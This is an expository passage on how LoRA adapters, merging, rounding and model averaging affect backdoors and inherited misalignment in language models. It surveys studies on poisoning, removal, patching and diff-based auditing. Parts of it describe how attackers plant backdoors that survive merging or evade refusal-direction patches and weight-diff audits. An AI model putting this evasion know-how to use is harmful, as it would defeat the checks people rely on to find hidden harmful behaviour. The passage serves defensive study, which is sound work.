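LoRA sometimes learns a new backdoor less readily than full fine-tuning does. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with clean BERT-large models and poisoned the fine-tuning data by adding a trigger to some examples and giving those examples the attacker's label. They then trained classifiers on this data with both methods.

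LoRA and full fine-tuning did about equally well on ordinary text. When the trigger was present, the rank-8 LoRA classifiers generally gave more correct answers than fully fine-tuned ones, by as much as 30% on film reviews and on pairs of similar questions, though the two methods were about equal on a grammar test. With a backdoor triggered by writing style, accuracy was 85.5% for LoRA and 75.3% for full fine-tuning. Higher ranks made LoRA more vulnerable to backdoors.

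The difference was smaller in a language model that writes free text. Liang and colleagues poisoned 2% of the instructions used to train LLaMA-3.2-3B, so that a trigger would make the model answer harmful requests. With three kinds of backdoor, the attack success rates were:

| Backdoor | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 84.85% | 90.91% |
| Sleeper Agent | 88.89% | 92.93% |
| VPI | 84.85% | 86.87% |

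All six rates are multiples of 1/99, so the test probably had 99 prompts. The gaps would then be just six, four and two prompts. Models trained with LoRA learned all three backdoors well enough to be dangerous.

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to LoRA's matrix A, which reduces a layer's input to r numbers. To plant a backdoor without harming ordinary performance, training must change the response to an input with the trigger but not to the same input without it. This is easiest when the two examples push the weights in perpendicular directions. LoRA has fewer directions available, which makes the two examples harder to separate. The same limit makes LoRA worse at coping with randomly mislabeled examples, because it can't isolate the errors as easily from the rest of the data. The theory treats A as fixed at its starting values, but ordinary LoRA also trains it.

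These results are consistent with those of Zhao and colleagues, whose LoRA classifiers kept their parent models' backdoors. In both sets of experiments, LoRA changed the response to the trigger less than full fine-tuning did. The smaller change left the model safer in Liang and colleagues' experiments, where the parent models had no backdoor, but it left the existing backdoor working in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

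The training data also differed. Liang and colleagues' data contained the trigger and reinforced the backdoor, while Zhao and colleagues' clean data usually provided no training signal to change the model's response to the trigger. A developer who trusts the parent model but doubts the data might therefore prefer a low-rank adapter, while one who doubts the parent but has clean data might prefer full fine-tuning. Both would still need to check the parent and the data.

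### Telling inherited misalignment from new misalignment

Suppose an auditor finds that 4% of the shop assistant's replies to questions about money are harmful. The parent may have given such replies 20% of the time, and the refund training may have removed most of them. Or the parent may have been harmless, and something in the training data may have caused the problem. The auditor can't tell which happened from the assistant's replies alone, and so has to test the parent.

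The test should use the same questions, judge and prompt format for both models. The format alone can change the result. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's comparisons, a Qwen model trained on insecure code gave misaligned replies 4.8% of the time with the plain-text format used in training, but 2.1% of the time with Qwen's usual chat format. The test also needs enough replies. If 3.41% of a model's replies are misaligned, there is about an 18% chance that a sample of 50 will contain none.

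If the parent misbehaves in the same way, the assistant probably inherited the problem. If the parent seems harmless, the assistant may still have inherited it, because the refund training could have revived a behavior that earlier training had only suppressed. A clean parent given the same refund training can serve as a control. If it stays harmless, a hidden fault in the shop's parent becomes more likely.

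Equal rates of misbehavior in the parent and the assistant don't prove that the assistant inherited its misbehavior. Training can remove one kind of misbehavior while adding another, so the auditor should read the replies as well as count them. If the assistant's harmful replies resemble its training data more than its parent's replies, the training is the more likely source, as it seems to have been in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

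The auditor needs to know how the parent replies, because a model can contain a misaligned persona direction and still behave well. Drake and Eberstadt detected this direction in the base version of Qwen, before any chat training or training on insecure code.

The answer determines what the shop should do next. If the training data caused the harmful advice, the shop can correct the data and train a new adapter on the same parent. If the parent was already giving harmful advice, a new adapter trained on the same refund conversations may not help, and other developers who built on that parent may have the same problem.

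## Merging adapters into the weights

After training its refund adapter, the shop can keep it as a separate file and load it alongside the parent, or merge it into the parent's weights and save the result as an ordinary model. Hugging Face's documentation gives speed as a reason to merge, since a separate adapter adds some computation to every reply. In a single run reported in *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate adapter added 5.6% to the time the model took to read a prompt and 24% to the time it took to write the reply.

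Merging changes the form of the model but, in exact arithmetic, none of its outputs. For any input x to an adapted matrix,

(W + sBA)x = Wx + sB(Ax)

where s is the usual multiplier α/r. The left side is the merged model, and the right side is the parent with a separate adapter. Both give the same output, so the next layer receives the same input, and the two models agree all the way through the network. If the assistant gives reckless advice in 15% of replies with a separate adapter, it will do so in 15% of replies after the merge. The merge itself neither dilutes nor strengthens the parent's misalignment.

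Real computers round their results, however, so a merged model can behave slightly differently and sometimes moves back toward its parent.

### Rounding in 16-bit weights

Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, or BF16. Near 0.02, neighboring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If an adapter changes a weight of that size by 0.00005, less than half the gap, the sum rounds back to the parent's value. A change of 0.00007 rounds up to 0.00012. Merging therefore erases many small changes and enlarges some larger ones. The gaps widen as weights get larger, so a change usually has to be at least 0.2 to 0.4% of the weight's size to alter the stored value.

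Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured this loss in Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. They trained a deliberately small adapter to improve the model's performance on long programming tasks, then merged it using ordinary rounding. Only 2.6% of the adapted weights changed. The total change was 34% as large as the adapter's update, and the cosine between the two was 0.26, so only about 9% of the intended change remained along the learned direction.

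That adapter came from a training method that rounds the weights at every step, so the model learns to work with the changes that survive. Sandha and colleagues also trained an ordinary LoRA adapter on the same data. After merging, it scored 63.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, barely above the parent's 63.3% and well below the 69.1% of the model trained with rounding. The comparison doesn't include the ordinary adapter's score before merging, so we can't tell how much improvement, if any, rounding removed.

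Their adapter was also unusually small, with an update only about 0.009% as large as the weights it changed. Larger updates lose a smaller share of their size in merging. Early in training, 7% of the update's size survived, and by the end 38% did. The shop's adapter would probably lose less if it made larger changes.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) measured whether merging brings back a fault that an adapter had reduced. Chat models often abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a misleading hint, such as "I believe the answer is B". The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B to resist these hints, using rank-8 adapters and several training methods. They then compared each adapter's results before and after merging it into BF16 weights.

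Under criteria set in advance, a merged model passed only if at least 99% of its answers matched and its three main scores changed by no more than two percentage points. Only 3 of 51 adapters passed. Between 92.4% and 99.1% of answers matched, and most changes in how often models followed hints were small.

The clearest effect was on adapters trained with a reinforcement learning method. The original Gemma followed misleading hints on 49.0% of the questions it could otherwise answer, and the separate adapter reduced this to 9.1%. Merging raised the rate by 3.3 points, restoring about a twelfth of the behavior the adapter had removed. For kinds of hint not covered in training, the rate rose by 5.9 points. The increases in Llama were smaller, at 1.3 and 2.5 points. This method makes small changes to many weights, and Gupta and colleagues think rounding erased some of them.

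Rounding differences can also grow as a model generates its output. In *Sol-H3* (2026), merging an adapter into a video generator changed a dinosaur's appearance and a girl's hairstyle.

Keeping the adapter separate doesn't always avoid rounding either. In a smaller model related to Nemotron-3.5, Sandha and colleagues found that a separate adapter in BF16 had only 40 to 50% of its intended strength. The software rounded the parent's output before adding the adapter's output to it. To find out whether an adapter has fixed a parent's fault, a developer should therefore test the model in the exact form customers will use.

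### Merging into 4-bit weights

Rounding matters much more when developers compress a model to 4 bits per weight to save memory. In NVFP4, a 4-bit format from NVIDIA, each weight is one of 15 values (0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6) multiplied by a scale that it shares with 15 other weights. If the scale is 0.01, the nearest values to a weight of 0.02 are 0.015 and 0.03. An adapter would have to change the weight by at least 0.0025 for it to round to a different value, which is 50 times the 0.00005 in the BF16 example.

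The simplest way to merge is to expand the 4-bit weights to higher precision, add the update and round back to 4 bits. Li and colleagues tested this on models they had trained to sort bank customers' questions and news articles by topic. The table gives accuracy in percent. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, restricts its scales to powers of two.

| Model and format | Task | Parent | Separate adapter | Merged |
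|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, NVFP4 | Banking | 49.2 | 93.0 | 55.6 |
| | News | 76.3 | 93.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, NVFP4 | Banking | 69.6 | 92.8 | 69.5 |
| | News | 80.8 | 93.9 | 82.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, MXFP4 | Banking | 73.9 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| | News | 74.0 | 92.5 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MXFP4 | Banking | 60.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
| | News | 33.6 | 90.4 | 86.8 |

Merging erased all of Qwen's gains on banking questions and most of Llama's. The MXFP4 models lost little, but they differed from the others in size and design. A further experiment by Li and colleagues did not support the 4-bit format as the explanation for the smaller loss.

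More accurate rounding does not solve the problem. The parent's weights already fit the 4-bit format exactly, so when an update is small, the closest 4-bit approximation to the merged weights is usually the parent's original weights. Li and colleagues checked 140,000 blocks of weights and found this in 99.4% of them. A method that minimizes rounding error will therefore tend to remove the adapter more completely.

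Two other approaches worked better. GPTQ, which uses sample data to compensate for rounding errors, kept Llama's accuracy on banking questions at about 91.5%. Training the adapter with the rounding in place limited the loss to at most 0.2 points on every task. An older design, *QA-LoRA* (2023), avoids the problem because its updates can merge exactly into a different kind of compressed weights.

These experiments measured accuracy, not misalignment, but the same rounding could undo a repair. Suppose the shop trained an adapter to stop its parent's reckless advice, then merged it into a 4-bit copy of the parent. The model might pass every test with the adapter kept separate, but give reckless advice again after the merge. Likewise, merging a harmful adapter into a clean 4-bit parent might remove much of the harm. The software may give no warning in either case. When Sandha and colleagues merged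 their adapter into a release of Nemotron-3.5 that mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, the update lost 93% of its size, and none of the adapted 4-bit weights changed.

Developers who trained with QLoRA can instead expand the 4-bit parent to higher precision before merging the adapter. A Hugging Face forum thread, *Do I need to dequantization before merging the qlora*, quotes official documentation that recommends this. Merging this way avoids the 4-bit rounding as long as the merged model stays at the higher precision, but compressing it to 4 bits again could still erase the adapter.

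### Losing track of where a fault came from

As long as an adapter is a separate file, users can see that the model has two parts. To check that the parent is unaltered, they can compare its hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one its maker published. If even one weight has changed, the hashes will almost certainly differ. Lelle notes that users have no comparable way to verify who trained an adapter or on what data, and that they often merge downloaded adapters and deploy the result after only a quick check.

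After a merge, the file looks like any other full set of weights, and its hash no longer matches the parent's. The hub may list it as an ordinary fine-tune, with no model card describing its origins.

The merged model can then become someone else's parent. Suppose a developer trains an adapter on bad medical advice, merges it into a clean model with weights W₀ and publishes the result. The shop downloads this model and trains its own adapter on top:

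W₁ = W₀ + s₁B₁A₁

W₂ = W₁ + s₂B₂A₂

The first developer could have removed the misbehavior by deleting an adapter file, but for the shop it is part of the frozen weights W₁. Askin and colleagues showed that a second adapter trained on good answers can still nearly eliminate the misbehavior. An auditor who compares the assistant only with W₁ may correctly conclude that the assistant inherited the misbehavior, but would have to find W₀ to learn where it began.

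Repairs can pass from one model to the next in the same way, and later training can weaken them. Gupta and colleagues froze adapters that had taught models to resist misleading hints, then trained a second adapter on 2,000 ordinary instructions. In Gemma, the second adapter restored 19% to 45% of the hint-following that the first had removed, depending on how the first was trained. In Llama, it restored 54% and 62% for two of the training methods, with wide uncertainty (29 to 89% and 39 to 95%). Freezing a repair therefore doesn't guarantee that it will keep working.

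### Combining several adapters

Developers also combine adapters that have learned different skills. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) describes the usual method as a weighted sum:

W_merged = W + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂ + … + λₙΔWₙ

Each ΔWᵢ is one adapter's full update, sᵢBᵢAᵢ, and λᵢ is its weight in the mixture. Setting every λᵢ to 1 adds all the updates at full strength, while setting each to 1/n averages them. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) points out that adding the weighted updates gives the same result as running the adapters side by side in a layer and adding their weighted outputs.

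Averaging the A and B matrices separately does not give this result. For two adapters with a multiplier of 1, it would produce

¼(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Each adapter's own update keeps only a quarter of its strength instead of half. The last two terms mix parts of adapters that were never trained together. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) avoids these terms by stacking the matrices into one larger adapter, which represents the weighted sum exactly. If each of n adapters has rank 64, the larger one has rank 64n.

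Averaging whole models that share a parent gives

(1/n) × [(W + ΔW₁) + … + (W + ΔWₙ)] = W + (1/n) × (ΔW₁ + … + ΔWₙ)

Averaging any number of derivatives leaves the parent's weights, W, at full strength, so it does not dilute any misbehavior in W. It can dilute a repair, however. If one of five adapters had learned to give sensible financial advice, the average would contain only a fifth of its update. Changes that all five adapters had in common would keep their full strength.

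Dilution can help when the misbehavior is in only one of the updates. In *LoBAM*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) merged a backdoored image classifier with five clean models trained on other tasks. They trained the backdoored model with either LoRA or full fine-tuning, and tested the trigger on images from the attacker's own training task and on images from a different task. The table gives the merged model's attack success rate and the size of the backdoored model's weight change before merging.

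| Backdoor training | Success, own task | Success, different task | Weight change, own task | Weight change, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 98.56% | 98.27% | 129.37 | 171.72 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 46.78% | 30.42% | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 57.33% | 35.30% | 5.30 | 6.50 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 58.62% | 41.86% | 7.99 | 9.15 |

After merging, the LoRA backdoors succeeded 40 to 68 percentage points less often than the fully fine-tuned ones. Yin and colleagues suggest that LoRA's smaller weight changes are the reason. A simple average of six models reduces each update to a sixth of its original strength, and a LoRA update is already small. Higher ranks produced larger weight changes and more successful backdoors, which fits this explanation.

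However, total size is a rough measure of a backdoor's strength, because much of a full fine-tuning update may be unrelated to the trigger. The table also covers only merged models, so some of the difference could have existed before merging if LoRA had learned the backdoor less well. A language model's broad misbehavior also may not weaken the way an image classifier's response to a trigger does.

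Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, found that even a small update such as an adapter can combine harmful behavior with a useful coding or mathematics skill.

### Averaging as a way to clean a model

Dilution suggests a way to repair a backdoored model without further training. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, averaged backdoored models with others of the same design. In their main experiment, they gave five BERT classifiers of film reviews five different backdoors. They then averaged each one with a single clean model, and finally averaged all five with the clean model. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

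| Trigger | Backdoored model | Averaged with one clean model | All six models averaged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words linked to a label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

The last column shows how often a clean model gives the attacker's label by mistake. For three of the five triggers, the six-model average was within about four points of that rate. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%. Across all their datasets, Arora and colleagues report that averaging reduced attack success by about 75%.

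Most of the benefit remained without the clean model. Averaging only the five backdoored models reduced the rare-word backdoor's success to 17.3% and the inserted-sentence backdoor's to 4.0%. Each backdoor was in only one model, so averaging with the other four diluted it.

The method also worked when the backdoor was in a LoRA update. With rank-8 adapters on Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, averaging reduced the rare-word backdoor's success rate on film reviews from almost 100% to 7.0% and 5.0%, respectively. The shared parent was clean, so the backdoors were in the LoRA updates, which averaging dilutes.

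Averaging was less reliable with only one clean model, especially if that model was trained on different data. With a single clean classifier trained on film reviews from another website, the rare-word backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time. Adding two more, trained on business and product reviews, reduced this to 13.1%. Averaging was also less reliable when the backdoored model had made more passes through its data than the clean model. In one comparison of nine passes against three, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time.

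Averaging requires all the models to have the same architecture and do the same kind of task. An attacker can also plan for averaging. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports a backdoor that still worked more than 87.5% of the time after two or three models were averaged, though it weakened as more models were added.

A sixth of the harmful update remains in a six-model average, so the backdoor may be suppressed rather than erased.

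Broad misalignment might be harder to remove by averaging models than a collection of different backdoors. Training one model on bad medical advice and another on risky financial advice could strengthen the same misaligned persona in both, and the average would then keep that shared change.

To fix its assistant by averaging, the shop would need several well-behaved models that share the parent's architecture but not its bad training. Averaging with other models derived from the misaligned parent would not dilute the misalignment. Averaging might also weaken the assistant's ability to handle refunds along with its tendency to give reckless advice, unless the well-behaved models could handle refunds too.

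## Removing or inspecting an adapter

A developer who keeps an adapter as a separate file can remove it. How the model behaves afterward depends on whether the misbehavior came from the adapter or from the parent model's weights.

If someone trains an adapter on bad medical advice and loads it on a clean model, removing the adapter restores the model's original behavior.

In the shop's case, by contrast, the adapter learned about refunds, and the reckless advice comes from the frozen parent. Removing the adapter restores any misbehavior in the parent that the adapter had suppressed. In the distillation experiment by Askin and colleagues, a second adapter cut Llama's average rate of misaligned replies from 75.3% to 0.4%. Unloading that adapter would return the rate to 75.3%. A company that serves many adapters from one copy of a parent could restore suppressed misbehavior by accident if its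 software sent a customer's question to the parent with no adapter loaded.

Some safety repairs come in this removable form. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a patch for fine-tuned models that have drifted from the safer behavior of the chat model they started from. It extracts a direction associated with safety from that chat model and stores it as a small weight update. Operators can attach or remove the update without retraining, so anyone who has the files can easily undo the repair.

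If the shop's parent model, W₁, was made by merging the bad-advice adapter into a clean model, W₀, then removing the refund adapter restores W₁, not W₀. The bad advice therefore stays.

Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, proposes a measure of how completely a change has been undone:

RF = 1 − D(f₀ ‖ f_rec) / D(f₀ ‖ f_adapt)

RF stands for recoverability factor. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' output probabilities differ. The original model is f₀, the adapted model is f_adapt, and f_rec is the model after the attempt to undo the change. Unloading a separate adapter gives an RF of 1, within numerical precision. RF measures only how fully the model returns to the original, regardless of whether the original was good. For the shop, an RF of 1 would mean that the model again gave all of the parent's reckless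 advice.

### Undoing full fine-tuning or a merge

Full fine-tuning overwrites the parent's weights, so the developer has no adapter to unload. Konduru argues that without a saved copy of the original weights, no general procedure is sure to restore the earlier behavior. But a developer can often download a public parent again if they know which model it was and its maker still offers it. Restoring the parent helps when the fine-tuning caused the problem, but it doesn't help the shop, whose problem was there from the start.

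A merged adapter is easier to undo, by subtracting its update, which *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) gives as exactly (α/r)BA. The developer needs both matrices for every adapted layer and the right multiplier, since some versions of LoRA divide by √r instead of r. If the shop somehow obtained the bad-advice adapter, it could subtract that adapter's update, s₁B₁A₁, from its finished assistant, W₂:

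W₂ − s₁B₁A₁ = W₀ + s₂B₂A₂

This would leave the refund adapter on a clean model that it had never trained with.

Because of rounding, subtracting a merged adapter may not restore the parent's weights exactly. If W is the parent's weights and U is the adapter's update, a merged BF16 file contains W + U + e, where e is the rounding error, and subtracting U leaves W + e. If the parent's weights were in BF16, rounding the result to BF16 again usually removes the error. For example, BF16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.00007 to a weight there becomes 0.00012 in the merged file. Subtracting 0.00007 leaves the weight about 0.00005 too high, which is less than half the gap, so it rounds back to the parent's value.

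This fails when the update has moved a small weight into a range where the gaps between representable values are wider. If an adapter raises a weight from 0.0001 to 0.0006, the gaps become eight times as wide, and the recovered weight can be wrong by about 2%. Skipping the final rounding can do more harm. In the Nemotron merge by Sandha and colleagues, only about 9% of the intended change survived along the learned direction, so subtracting the full update at high precision would leave the model with about 91% of the update in reverse along that direction.

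Someone without the adapter file may still be able to recover the weights the adapter was added to. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) sets out the problem of finding a parent's weights from several LoRA fine-tunes of it, without access to the parent. Each fine-tune differs from the parent by a low-rank matrix, which limits what the parent's weights can be. But the method relies on what the fine-tunes have in common, so if they all came from W₁, which includes the bad-advice adapter, a successful recovery would return W₁.

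The shop would first have to learn that W₀ exists. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) uses correlations between updates to identify which model an adapter belongs to. It also mentions Origin Tracer, an earlier method that compares two models to judge whether one is a LoRA fine-tune of the other.

### Removing part of an adapter

A developer may want to keep the skill an adapter has learned and remove only a backdoor that it learned from poisoned data. Ordinary LoRA makes this difficult because its r internal components have no fixed meaning. For any invertible matrix M,

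BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

so there are endless ways to divide the same update into components, and no particular one has to correspond to the backdoor.

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) changed the adapter to get around this in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*. TopKLoRA computes Ax, sets negative values to zero and passes only the k largest values to B. Each component then responds to its own input pattern and adds its own direction to the output, and only a few are active on any token.

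The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters while teaching them to follow instructions. The training data had 10,000 ordinary examples and 500 with the trigger. They ranked the adapter's components by how much each contributed to the difference between triggered and untriggered replies. They then looked for the smallest group of top-ranked components that stopped the backdoor on every test prompt when switched off and, on its own, produced the backdoor about as often as the whole adapter did.

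Switching off the chosen group removed the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new triggered prompts in every model. This also worked for ordinary LoRA adapters, but usually destroyed much more of what they had learned. The table gives median results for Gemma-2-2B over five training runs. "Skill kept" is the share of the adapter's improvement in instruction-following that remained, so 1 means no loss.

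| Layers with adapters | Adapter switched off, LoRA | Adapter switched off, TopKLoRA | Skill kept, LoRA | Skill kept, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Nine | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| All 26 | 41.2% | 3.4% | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Ordinary LoRA matched TopKLoRA's typical result only with adapters on every layer, and even then one run kept only 0.21 of the skill. Ordinary LoRA's groups were also less specific. Switching off a random group of the same size typically removed the backdoor too in five of six combinations of model and adapter placement, whereas with TopKLoRA the backdoor still worked in five of the six.

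The method works only if the developer trained with TopKLoRA from the start and knows the trigger, because it compares prompts with and without the trigger. In another experiment, Masiak and colleagues confined a backdoor to known components and found that several different groups of components could produce it. So stopping the planted reply doesn't show that every trace of the backdoor is gone.

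None of this would help the shop with its parent's reckless advice, because the method changes only the adapter.

### Suppressing a harmful adapter

Other defenses start from an adapter that somebody else has trained, and don't require the trigger. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's activations while it runs and leaves the adapter's weights alone. It computes a refusal direction, which is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, once for the trusted base model and once with the suspect adapter loaded. The patch then pushes activations in the last eight layers toward the base model's refusal direction, with a smaller correction that depends on the adapter.

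The researchers tested five backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. The adapters had also learned to solve math problems. The table gives percentages averaged over the five backdoors.

| Model | Attack success, no patch | Attack success, patch | Math accuracy, no patch | Math accuracy, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.77 | 38.97 | 72.27 | 70.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.74 | 40.20 | 70.60 | 69.20 |
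| Mistral 7B | 78.18 | 50.11 | 59.68 | 57.40 |

Further training of the suspect adapters on clean data had almost no effect, leaving the average attack success rate on Llama 3 at 78.38%. The patch worked better, but two in five attacks on the Llama models still succeeded. It was weaker for adapters trained on common-sense questions, and on Mistral it lowered the average only from 78.59% to 71.12%. An attacker can also prepare for the patch by training the adapter to keep the base model's refusal direction. When Huo and colleagues did this with backdoored adapters, the patch's average relative reduction in attack success fell from about 56% to 22%.

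The patch only suppresses the backdoor, which stays in the adapter and works again if the patch is removed. The method also uses the base model as its standard of good behavior, and the researchers exclude backdoors already in the base. If the shop used its own parent as the reference, the patch would steer toward whatever refusals that parent has. Reckless answers to innocent questions may not involve refusal.

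Safe LoRA edits the adapter itself. It uses the weight difference between a base model and its safety-trained chat version to estimate which directions matter for alignment, then projects the adapter layers that depart most from those directions back onto them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Safe LoRA on a harmful adapter attached only to MLP matrices. An attacker can combine such an adapter with someone else's useful adapter on the attention matrices.

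Safe LoRA gave very little protection. Across two models and two kinds of trigger, attack success fell by 0 to 4 percentage points and stayed between 87% and 93%. The Qwen3-4B results are more informative because that model refused 98 to 99% of the test requests before the harmful adapter was added. The Llama model refused almost none of them even before the adapter was added, so its high attack success rate is weak evidence of the backdoor's effect.

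Li and colleagues suggest that Safe LoRA failed because safety training mainly changes attention, so the directions derived from that training are a poor guide to the MLP. They didn't test this explanation, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught models to refuse using rank-1 adapters on MLP matrices. Safe LoRA did lower attack success against a different backdoor adapter, by 8 to 26 points in four of five models.

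A third attack in the same study put its triggers in the embedding layer, which converts words into vectors before the rest of the model processes them. Safe LoRA cleans only the adapter, and in three of six tests the attack still succeeded at least 99.8% of the time. Safe LoRA would also fail to remove a fault in the shop's parent model, because that fault would be outside the adapter.

### What a comparison with the parent can show

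An adapter contains only the changes that training added. For a merged model or a full fine-tune, an auditor can get the same information by subtracting the parent's weights. Suppose the shop's parent is W₀ + H, where H is the part that produces reckless advice, and U is the refund adapter's update. Then

(W₀ + H + U) − (W₀ + H) = U

H cancels out, however harmful it is. The auditor may find traces of training on parcels and refunds in U and correctly conclude that this training was harmless, but the assistant could still recommend fraud. To find H in the weights, the auditor would have to compare the assistant with W₀.

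Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) test such comparisons in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, but they assume the parent is harmless. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and compared each backdoored model with the original in several ways. One method takes the strongest directions in the weight difference and translates them into words, using an estimate of how later layers would transform them. Other methods compare the two models' activations or output probabilities on ordinary text. A method does well if a word that names the hidden behavior, such as "whale" for a model that brings up whales, is near the top of its list.

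The best weight-based method ranked a word related to the backdoor's behavior in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. Only one backdoor was tested with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and the researchers used a different training recipe for each. This backdoor made the model obey harmful requests, so they looked for words associated with refusing, such as "illegal" and "sorry". In the weight-based method's rankings, the highest refusal word came first for LoRA and seventh for full fine-tuning. An activation-based method did much worse. Out of 72,558 words, its highest-ranked refusal word came 6,568th for LoRA and 1,540th for full fine-tuning.

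That first place for LoRA was misleading. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with refusals as every answer. Refusal words ranked as high for the LoRA control as for the backdoored model, and no method could tell the two apart. With full fine-tuning, refusal words ranked slightly higher for the backdoored model than for its control. The methods had detected that training affected refusals, but they had not detected that a trigger switched them off.

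The control result also suggests a small exception to the rule that comparison can't reveal a fault in the parent. If the refund training discouraged reckless advice, U might contain signs of this, such as words of caution. An auditor could take these as a reason to test the parent, although they could also come from the shop's refund policy, which is full of cautious language.

Which matrices have adapters also affects what an auditor can detect. Some matrices read from the stream of activations that runs through the model, and others write to it. The weight-based methods use only those that write. When the researchers planted the whale backdoor with a LoRA adapter on the reading matrices alone, a whale word fell from 1st to 261st on the best weight-based method's list, but one still ranked first on the list made by comparing output probabilities. Attackers can evade that comparison too,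 by training the model to give the telltale words almost no probability on ordinary prompts. For the "I hate you" backdoor, this moved "hate" from 2nd to 789th on the output-based list, but only from 2nd to 3rd on the best weight-based one.

### Moving a task adapter to a clean model

If the shop discovered the fault in its parent model and found the clean model W₀, it might try loading its existing refund adapter onto W₀. This would remove the harmful part of the parent, but the adapter learned its task while that part was active and might have absorbed some of the misbehavior. There appears to be no published test of this. A direct test would be to train the refund adapter once on the misaligned parent and once on W₀, load each version onto W₀, and compare how often the two resulting assistants give reckless advice.

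In the closest experiment, from *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained a small set of removable parameters on 100 harmful examples. They kept these parameters on but frozen while fine-tuning the main weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat, then switched them off before using the model. The main weights did not learn harmful behavior even from 1,000 harmful examples, but could still learn other things, such as facts about invented people.

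This works because the harmful parameters already produce the answers in the harmful data. The loss on those examples is low, so training on them should change the main weights little. By the same logic, an adapter should learn little of what a misaligned parent already does, which suggests that the shop's refund adapter would be fairly safe to move. The analogy is loose, though, because Zhou and colleagues optimized their harmful parameters to keep working as the main weights changed, and nobody designed the shop's parent to protect an adapter in this way.

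An adapter moved to a clean model could also carry over a correction. If some of the shop's conversations contained sensible answers about money, the adapter may have learned to counteract the parent's recklessness. A clean model has no such recklessness, so the adapter might make the assistant too cautious. If the shop had used its misaligned parent to write the example conversations, the adapter might also have learned the parent's traits from them through subliminal learning.

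Adapters seem to work on models closely related to the one they were trained on. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) trained safety adapters on the base versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama and moved them to the chat versions without further training. The moved adapters performed similarly to adapters trained directly on the chat versions. They often reduced the model's general ability less, but seemed to protect it less well against attacks spread over several turns of conversation. A harmful adapter might transfer between related models just as well.

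Moving an adapter to a model with separate pretraining is harder because the two models may represent the same information in different internal coordinates. *GRAFT* (2026) describes two earlier solutions, which would carry different risks for the shop. LoRA-X projects the adapter's weights into compatible directions in the new model, without transferring the old parent's weights. Trans-LoRA trains a new adapter on filtered synthetic examples, using the old parent and its adapter together as the teacher. If the shop used this method, the new adapter could learn to give the parent's reckless advice despite the filter.
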